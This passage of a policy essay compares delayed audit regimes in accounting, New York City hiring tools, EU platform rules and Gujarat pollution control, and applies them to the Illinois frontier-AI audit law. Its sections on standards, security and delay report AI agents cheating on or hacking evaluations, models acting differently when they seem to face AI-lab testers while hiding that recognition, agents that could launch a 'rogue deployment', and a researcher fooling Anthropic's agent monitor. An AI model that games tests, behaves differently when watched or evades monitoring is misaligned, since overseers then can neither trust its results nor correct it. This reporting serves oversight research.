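The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, promised that this extension would be the last. According to Cooley's *SEC extends SOX 404(b) compliance date—again—for non-accelerated filers*, she seemed to mean it, unless Congress stepped in. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which permanently exempted these small companies from the auditor's report (Pillsbury, *Dodd-Frank Act Exempts Non-Accelerated Filers From Auditor*). The last deadline had applied to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2010, so the exemption probably came before any small company had to file a report. In 2020 the SEC widened the exemption to cover more companies with yearly revenue below $100 million (Grant Thornton, *SEC expands ICFR independent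 audit exemption*).

The audits of large companies continued once they began, but the SEC kept postponing those of small companies, and they never started. The delay may have contributed to this by giving opponents more chances to win an exemption. But small companies also had a better case for an exemption than large ones, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small budget. Pillsbury expected the exemption to reduce small companies' costs significantly. The audits might still have been worth their cost, because investors might have benefited from more reliable accounts.

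The cost argument is much weaker for frontier AI because the companies the Illinois law covers are so much larger. Missing guidance is a better reason for delay in AI than it was in accounting, where auditors already knew how to examine a company's books. But Sarbanes-Oxley had an agency and an oversight board that produced the guidance, while Illinois has not given anyone that job.

Illinois's start date is harder to move, though, because legislators would have to amend the statute. The SEC could postpone the small-company audits by changing its own rules. The FRONTIER Act's independent assessments are more exposed to repeated delay, because they can't begin until an official grants a licence.

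### New York City: few audits and a weak inspector

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and gender bias and post the results online. The city enacted the law in late 2021 but delayed its start twice while officials wrote the rules. It took effect in July 2023, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded.

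The required calculation is simple. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 35/50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices telling applicants about the software from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate could differ at warehouses or restaurants, for example.

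The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and those that did could largely decide for themselves whether the law applied. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

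The audit results that employers published look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although people in the auditing industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market would fail that test. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A plausible reason, given in *Null Compliance*, is that a bad ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case. Risking the city's fine, at most $1,500 a day for each violation, might cost an employer less than risking such a case.

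City officials did little to find such cases. The New York State Comptroller reviewed their enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the right department.

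During the delay of about a year and a half, the city wrote detailed rules for calculating bias, but its officials still couldn't reliably spot a faulty audit. DLA Piper reports that the department hadn't consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. After the review, the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

AI developers will find it harder to argue that an audit law doesn't apply to them. The Illinois thresholds depend on computing power and revenue, and there are so few large developers that journalists would notice a missing report. But developers may be just as tempted to hide bad results, since an audit that lists a serious breach gives the attorney general grounds for a fine. Developers also control the redactions. State officials will have to judge long, redacted technical reports, which is harder than checking tables of ratios, as New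 York City's officials mostly did.

### Platform audits that began with draft rules

The European Union chose to require audits of the largest online platforms and search engines before the methods for auditing them were settled. Under its Digital Services Act, an independent auditor checks each year whether services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU comply with the law, including its requirement to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to society. These audits are probably the closest precedent for frontier AI, because the companies are large, their systems are complicated, and many of the harms are hard to measure.

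The first audit period under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) ran from 25 August 2023 to 25 August 2024, according to Holistic AI's *The conclusion of the first independent DSA audit period*. In May 2023 the European Commission had only draft audit rules and hoped to adopt final ones by the end of the year. Tremau's *The DSA audits* warned that auditors would have few benchmarks. For example, there were few studies or indicators for judging how a platform affects its users' physical health.

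The auditors still found many faults. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 platforms audited in the first year got an adverse or qualified overall opinion, meaning the auditor found at least some failures or had reservations. This counts against the fear that auditors will always flatter the companies that pay them. The criticism was mostly about particular duties, though. KPMG (2026), apparently counting the opinions on each duty separately, found that positive opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%.

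The auditors did not all apply the same tests, so it is hard to know how much the platforms improved. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* found that, in audits of recommender systems, which choose what users see, the results depended on the audit firm and how it defined key terms. Suppose two platforms must explain how their feeds rank posts. One platform's auditor might check only that an explanation exists, while the other's compares it with the code. Both platforms could pass, but only the second audit would show users that the explanation is true.

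KPMG (2025) found that the reports generally had the same structure, with a description of the tests and a conclusion for each article of the law. That makes differences between audits easier to find but doesn't remove them. According to Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* (2024), some platforms left out of the audit certain provisions that they had decided placed no duty on them. KPMG and Deloitte are large audit firms, so they have an interest in how people see this market.

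Bertuzzi (2024), in *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*, reported that a Commission official thought the first round of DSA audits was largely a success and noted that many companies were already correcting their own faults. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found many of the reports unambitious. Most came from the "Big Four" accounting firms, and the auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to examine systemic risks in any depth. But he found some of the disclosures useful, including the benchmarks that platforms had set for their own compliance.

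Both views could be right. Auditors can do useful work on clear duties before standards exist, while avoiding the vague duties where their judgment matters most. That suggests an early compliance audit of an AI developer would be worth having, but that auditors might be timid about judging whether its safeguards are adequate unless the law required them to.

The audits also have little effect if the company can ignore them. X, the social network, hired a new auditor, BDO, instead of working on its previous auditor's recommendations, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have wanted a more lenient auditor, as banks did when they shopped for credit ratings, but the switch alone doesn't prove it. The Illinois act lets an AI developer choose its auditor, and nothing in the act would stop the developer from switching auditors instead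 of acting on recommendations.

Comparing AI audits could be even harder than comparing platform audits. The platforms share one set of legal duties, while auditors in Illinois will measure each AI developer against its own framework. Platform auditors can also sample harm that is already happening, such as illegal posts that moderators missed, while AI auditors have much less data for judging the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

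### Gujarat: changing who chooses and pays

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits. The factories chose and paid their auditors. Its order included some of the safeguards that people now suggest for AI: auditors needed certification, could lose it for false reports, and could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row.

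Thirteen years later the system was still producing unreliable reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but auditing a typical textile plant properly would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator to test whether different incentives would help (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

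They took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

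The engineers also repeated some readings at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but by the engineers' measurements only 41% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Many of the reported figures were just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention.

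Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from attracting better auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in wastewater. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures tentative.

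The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors and the visiting engineers would eventually collude.

For AI, the result supports a pooled fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose, as long as someone also assigns the auditors and checks their work. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher fees alone would probably have achieved little, because auditors could have kept the extra money and reported as before. They also suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn about the client, which would include frontier AI.

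Checking an AI auditor's work is harder than checking a smoke reading. The engineers in Gujarat used the same instruments as the auditors and compared the results with a legal limit. A second AI evaluator could repeat a test of a biological-weapons filter if the company kept the same version of the model available. But two honest evaluators could still disagree about the chance of a catastrophe.

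The number of companies matters too. If there were five developers and each audit had a one-in-five chance of a repeat check, about one year in three would have no checks (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). With so few companies, a regulator could repeat part of every audit instead.

More honest audits barely changed the share of pollution readings that met the legal limits. The reductions in pollution came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish by cutting off their electricity or threatening closure. The fines in Illinois are unlikely to put the same pressure on a large AI developer.

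## The reasons for waiting, tested across the cases

Legislators and companies have chosen very different start dates for outside checks and have seldom explained why. The table below lists the American bills, the European code, the company proposals and the voluntary arrangements. A dash in the last column means we found no stated reason for the timing.

| Case | Outside check | Start date or condition | Form of postponement | Stated reason |
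|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Yearly audit | 1 January 2026 | Fixed date | — |
| RAISE Act as introduced, New York, 2025 | Yearly audit | 90th day after becoming law | Short fixed delay | — |
| RAISE Act as enacted | None | None | Audit removed | — |
| HB 4668, Michigan, 2025 bill | Yearly audit | 1 January 2026 | Fixed date | — |
| SB 53, California, July 2025 version | Yearly compliance audit | 1 January 2030 | Fixed date | Auditing industry needed time to grow |
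| SB 53 as enacted | None | None | Audit removed | "To address opposition concerns" |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Yearly compliance audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company qualifies | Fixed date | — |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California, 2026 | Voluntary audits; auditors must register from 2029 | None for developers | No audit duty | — |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 bill | Yearly compliance audit | One year after enactment | Fixed delay | — |
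| FRONTIER Act, 2026 bill | Assessment of safeguards by a licensed verifier | One year after the first licence | Conditional | — |
| American AI Security Act, 2026 bill | NSA review before release | After Commerce Department regulations | Conditional | — |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Outside evaluation before release | In force, with an exception if the developer finds no qualified evaluator | Conditional exception | Evaluators may be unavailable |
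| Anthropic, March 2024 | Testing, and audits of companies' own tests | After practice runs | Conditional | Nobody yet knew which tests were appropriate |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Unspecified verification | None | Undated endorsement | — |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | None | None | No audit duty | Test methods change quickly; no agreed standards |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Review of models and risk reports | Within six months of enactment | Short fixed delay | — |
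| Anthropic, October 2026 draft bill | Periodic evaluation | No date reported | Unclear | — |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Compulsory tests; embedded evaluators | No date reported | Apparently undated | — |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Independent audits | None | Undated endorsement | — |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Yearly compliance audit | None, or after common standards | Undated or conditional | — |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Technical assessments | After CAISI certifies assessors | Conditional | New institutions need time to build capacity |
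| White House Accord, 2026 | External auditor, voluntary | Companies to hire one by 31 December 2026 | Short fixed delay | — |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators, 2026 | Narrow reviews inside the company | Agreements announced in November 2026 | Fuller access undated | No standards for embedded evaluation |

The Michigan bill would have started audits about six months after its introduction in June 2025, according to *AI Audits*.

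Because the texts explain little, most arguments for waiting come from committee staff, trade groups, companies and researchers. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study that Ziosi co-wrote, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may lock in a policy that doesn't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they act late.

### Too few auditors

Requiring audits before competent auditors exist could do harm. Developers would hire whoever was available, and the public might trust reports by people who didn't understand what they were checking. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko (2026) interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise some of the work goes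 unchecked.

The specialist groups are small, but their funding is growing quickly. CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff and had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, which tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, had grown from eight employees to about 30 during the year and raised $40 million. Apollo had 15 to 20 staff in January, according to Brundage and colleagues, and has since promised six people to OpenAI for four months.

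Accounting firms have far more people, but it is unclear how many could work on frontier AI. CNBC groups Accenture with the accounting and auditing firms. Anthropic has arranged for employees of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to work inside Anthropic and test its safeguards.

The headcounts overstate the supply of auditors for an audit like the one in Illinois. METR says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it makes heavy use of free access to their models. In Illinois the developer will normally pay its auditor, so METR might have to work unpaid or decline. Vals AI has experience measuring performance, which is a different skill from checking whether managers followed a release rule.

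The number of people needed depends on how deep the audits go. This estimate assumes that auditors spend three-quarters of their time on audits and the rest on training and research:

staff needed = developers × team size × (months ÷ 12) ÷ 0.75

| Kind of audit | Assumed team and time | Staff for 6 developers | Staff for 15 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple compliance audit | 8 people, 3 months | 16 | 40 |
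| Deeper audit with repeated tests | 12 people, 6 months | 48 | 120 |
| An expert for every development role | 30 people, 6 months | 120 | 300 |

Six companies have signed the White House Accord, and the drafters of Europe's code expected it to cover at most 15. The team sizes are guesses, but they roughly fit published prices. The cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs $300,000 to $600,000, which would pay for two person-years at $150,000 to $300,000 each.

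On these figures, a shortage of auditors is a poor reason to delay simple compliance audits but a much better reason to phase in the most thorough ones. The simple audits would take 16 to 40 people, many of whom could be accountants. Deeper audits would take up a large share of the few hundred people who, according to Brundage and colleagues, do such work full time at specialised organisations. If Chiodo is right about matching every role, auditing 15 developers might take nearly all of those people.

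It is harder to settle whether demand has to come before supply. California's committee staff hoped that a distant date would encourage firms to hire and train people. But METR and Vals AI raised money before any American audit duty had begun, so a legal duty can't be the only way to create supply. Koivula and Tlaie give an older example. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the first of the TÜV inspection companies.

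Someone still has to pay for audits every year. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. Donors may willingly fund research into dangerous capabilities, but they are probably less keen to pay for a yearly check of test logs and signatures. A legal duty to be audited would help most with these routine checks because it would guarantee customers.

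The White House Accord may soon provide better evidence of whether auditors are scarce. The six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to a White House statement of 3 December in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A shortage can hardly justify waiting until 2028 if each company finds a competent auditor within those four weeks, but warnings of a shortage will be more credible if some companies hire firms without the necessary skills.

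### No settled standards

Evaluators openly acknowledge that they lack agreed standards, so honest auditors can reach opposite conclusions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says people haven't worked out how to effectively evaluate even the simplest form of AI. Testing several agents together adds more sources of variation.

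The model's behaviour can also depend on who seems to be testing it. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed the identity of the user. Models tended to give more cautious answers to users who appeared to work at AI labs. The effects were small on average, but they are getting harder to spot because newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user, as older models sometimes did.

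Audit results also depend on how evaluators score cheating. METR's "time horizon" for a model is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes apparently successful runs on long tasks in which the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. Suppose a model appears to complete 60 out of 100 eight-hour tasks but cheats on 20 of those 60. Counting cheating as success gives a 60% success rate and a horizon above eight hours, while counting it as failure gives 40% and a horizon below eight hours. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on this choice.

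The guidance available in 2026 covers only parts of an audit. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published advice on automated evaluations, mostly tests of what models can do. Australia's Department of Industry explains in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) that these tests score each answer without direct human judgment, often using another model. The advice should help someone run a biology test properly, but it is less useful to an auditor checking whether managers released a model too early. A summary by the UK AI Security Institute lists several basic questions as still open, including which measures evaluators should prioritise and how flexible their report templates should be.

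Evaluators have agreed more on their working conditions than on their methods. In September more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reports. They want companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. This wide support for outside checks doesn't settle how to score cheating or how much risk is acceptable.

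A compliance audit can avoid most of these disputes because it checks only whether a company kept its promises, but some promises depend on a measurement. If a company promised to hold back any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, the auditor would need to know how the company scored cheating. If the company had put its scoring rule in its framework, the auditor could check that nobody changed the rule after seeing the result. If it hadn't, the auditor could report that the promise was too vague to check.

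An audit of whether safeguards are adequate will involve disputes about measurement, but evaluators can give a reasoned opinion before anyone sets a pass mark. METR did this in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also judged that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company. Another evaluator who disagreed could publish the reasons.

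In a September post, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It announced Faculty's work in the same post, so it evidently didn't see the lack of standards as a reason to wait. Waiting for standards helps only if someone writes them in the meantime.

### Security and trade secrets

Every outside auditor gives attackers another place to look for a developer's secrets. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and attackers later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. But the incidents show that evaluators are already targets, and a small non-profit may find it harder to defend itself than a large developer does.

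Stolen model weights would be far more serious than a stolen key. But a compliance auditor doesn't need the weights, and Illinois lets a developer keep sensitive documents on its own premises. Even evaluators who test models rarely receive the weights. MINT Research reports that the team behind August's secure-enclave trial knew of no case in which an evaluator had received a frontier model's unprotected weights so that it could keep its test questions secret.

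Developers have also managed the risk when they wanted an outsider's help. Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the Frontier Risk Report. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. Anthropic learned about weaknesses that an attacker or a misbehaving model might have used.

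Giving several evaluation groups the same deep access, as the open letter also suggests, would increase the chance of a leak. If each of four groups had an independent 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99^4, or about 3.9%. A legislature might reasonably require deep access for one auditor and allow other evaluators less access.

Giving the audit report to a government could also expose trade secrets, because American public-records laws generally presume that people may see an agency's documents. *AI Audits* suggests publishing a redacted summary and letting regulators read the full version in a secure data room. Illinois exempts unredacted reports from records requests.

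These concerns justify restricting what auditors can copy or take away, but they justify a later start only if somebody needs time to build secure rooms, vet staff or test new equipment. A developer that already has a secure office and a confidentiality agreement for its employees could probably accommodate a compliance auditor within a few months.

### Cost

The auditor's fee is only part of the cost, because the company's staff have to find records and answer questions. If 20 employees who each cost the company $500,000 a year spent a month on the audit, their time would cost about $830,000. With a $1 million fee, the total would be about $1.8 million, or less than 0.4% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois covers.

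Audits could cost more if several governments each required their own. *AI Audits* suggests that a company prepare one set of evidence and reuse it in Europe and the American states, which would remove much of the duplication. An audit that delayed a profitable product could cost even more. That is a fair objection to mandatory testing before release, but a yearly compliance audit reviews past conduct and need not delay a release.

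Critics of the industry have a different worry about cost, which is that smaller rivals won't be able to afford to follow the rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in September of such "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). High thresholds limit this problem because start-ups below them are exempt, though the cost would still be harder on a company that has just crossed a threshold than on OpenAI.

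The possible benefit is harder to estimate. An audit that cost $1.8 million would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by 0.18 percentage points, or about one in 550. A smaller reduction would be enough if the loss were larger or included deaths. Nobody knows whether a compliance audit would reduce the risk that much.

Postponing an audit saves the fees for the years skipped, but it doesn't by itself make later audits cheaper. For companies this large, cost is a better reason to avoid duplicate audits than to wait.

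### False reassurance

A poor audit could be worse than none if people trusted it too much. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries that companies may test models just to reassure the public, though she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

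Auditors who work inside a company may also lose their independence. Chiodo told Krywko that they get a badge and a desk, join the Friday drinks and find it harder to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Penalties may be too light to counter this. Scholl notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000.

Suppose one developer in five has seriously broken its own framework. A good auditor finds 80% of such breaches, misses the other 20% and never raises a false alarm. If this auditor gives a company a clean report, the chance that the company still has a hidden breach is:

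(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 4.8%

If a weak auditor who finds only 30% of breaches reports none, the chance of a breach falls from 20% to 14.9%. Even the weak auditor's report therefore provides some information, but anyone who mistook this auditor for the good one would underestimate the danger by a factor of about three.

Auditors can reduce this danger by publishing their methods and stating what they could not check. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. Better incentives also help. In the pollution experiment in Gujarat, new rules on how auditors were chosen, paid and checked led to more honest reports.

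Delaying audits is a weak remedy for false reassurance, because companies publish reassuring reports about themselves in the meantime. The risk is a good reason to design audits carefully and give officials the power to act on the findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", Broadband Breakfast reports.

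### Political explanations

A law may need a late start date to pass. Opponents can more easily accept a duty that starts later, partly because they may hope to repeal it before then. Voters don't seem to be the obstacle, at least in California, where about three in four people said in a spring 2026 Carnegie survey that the government should require testing of advanced AI.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. California's SB 53 lost its audit clause even though the clause set a 2030 date. In Illinois, a Senate committee had unanimously backed a 2027 start before the date moved back a year. Schweikert quotes TechNet's objection to the audits from 20 May, the day after Senator Edly-Allen filed the later date, so the extra year had not satisfied that opponent. The delay may still have won votes in the legislature or helped secure the governor's signature.

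Companies may also prefer delay because they keep more control while outside checks are voluntary. OpenAI's November agreements let it limit what evaluators could see and, in some cases, publish. Anthropic is paying Faculty directly for its work, though it says pooled or government funding would be better in the long term. However, both companies backed the Illinois law, and Anthropic asked in June for a legal duty that would begin within six months.

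A company can keep much of its control even if audits start early. Illinois lets the developer choose its auditor and redact the report. A company that cared mainly about control might therefore accept an early date and lobby instead over who selects the auditor, what the auditor can read and who sees the findings.

Federal audits could also be a concession offered to win support for overriding state laws. Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act would both override some state laws, and companies would benefit if state duties ended before federal ones began. But a company could sincerely want both good audits and a single national rule. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) also describes Anthropic's text as an early draft among several competing proposals.

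Private letters, emails and marked-up drafts would be the best evidence of motive. If negotiators in Illinois wanted 2028 because companies or auditors needed another year to prepare, somebody probably wrote down what had to happen in that year. If they accepted that date to win votes, the drafts might show which objections disappeared when the date changed.

Public conduct is weaker evidence of whether caution is sincere. People who are sincerely cautious should be willing to name what is missing, give someone the job and money to provide it, and start with the audits that are already feasible. OpenAI does some of this in its June blueprint, which asks Congress to fund CAISI but sets no date even for the simpler compliance audits. California's 2030 clause cited a shortage of auditors but gave no agency the job of ending it.

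A company that wants to control its audits would probably keep resisting independent selection of auditors and full access for them, even after standards and qualified auditors exist. A company that mainly wants federal law to override state laws would probably lose interest in federal audits if Congress let stricter state laws stand. Representative Trahan's rewritten bill could test the second prediction, because it would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. If OpenAI continued to support the audit requirement on those terms, that would be good evidence that it wants more than relief from state regulation.

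### What a delay of 544 days could cost

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the first audit duty begins 544 days later, on 1 January 2028. METR's time horizon gives one rough way to measure what could change in between. Assume that the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, or 121.75 days, which is close to recent estimates. Then:

544 ÷ 121.75 ≈ 4.5 doublings, and 2^(544 ÷ 121.75) ≈ 22

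If the best model could complete an eight-hour task when the governor signed the law, the best model in January 2028 could complete one of about 177 hours, or more than four working weeks. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed pace, since task length would increase about sixfold if it doubled every seven months and about 62-fold if it doubled every three.

Part of this growth would have come before the audits even without the postponement. The first draft of the AI bill would have started audits on 1 January 2027, about 1.5 doublings after the signature. The year that legislators added accounts for the other three doublings, an eightfold increase.

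A model that can work 22 times as long is not necessarily 22 times as dangerous. The time horizon describes tasks that a model completes only half the time, and the estimate can change depending on how cheating is treated. METR's progress report found agents strongest at software work where progress is easy to verify, and significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. Those weaker skills could matter a great deal in a cyberattack or an attempt to escape human control.

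The calculation also gives absurd results over longer periods. The same pace would produce almost 13 doublings between the signing of SB 53 in September 2025 and the abandoned audit date of January 2030. Task length would grow from eight hours to about 28 years of full-time work for a person, and a few years of data can't support that forecast.

Counting releases avoids some of these problems. A developer that released a frontier model every three months would release about six during the 544 days. Suppose each release had a 5% chance of seriously violating the company's framework without anyone outside noticing. The chance of at least one such violation would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. Across six developers and 36 releases, it would be about 84%. The 5% is invented, and real audits would help replace it with evidence.

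Other checks will catch some problems during the wait. California can already fine a developer for breaking its own framework, the European Commission can demand documents, and embedded evaluators may find dangerous behaviour that a compliance auditor would miss. The added harm from Illinois's delay is therefore limited to breaches that an auditor would have found and these checks miss.
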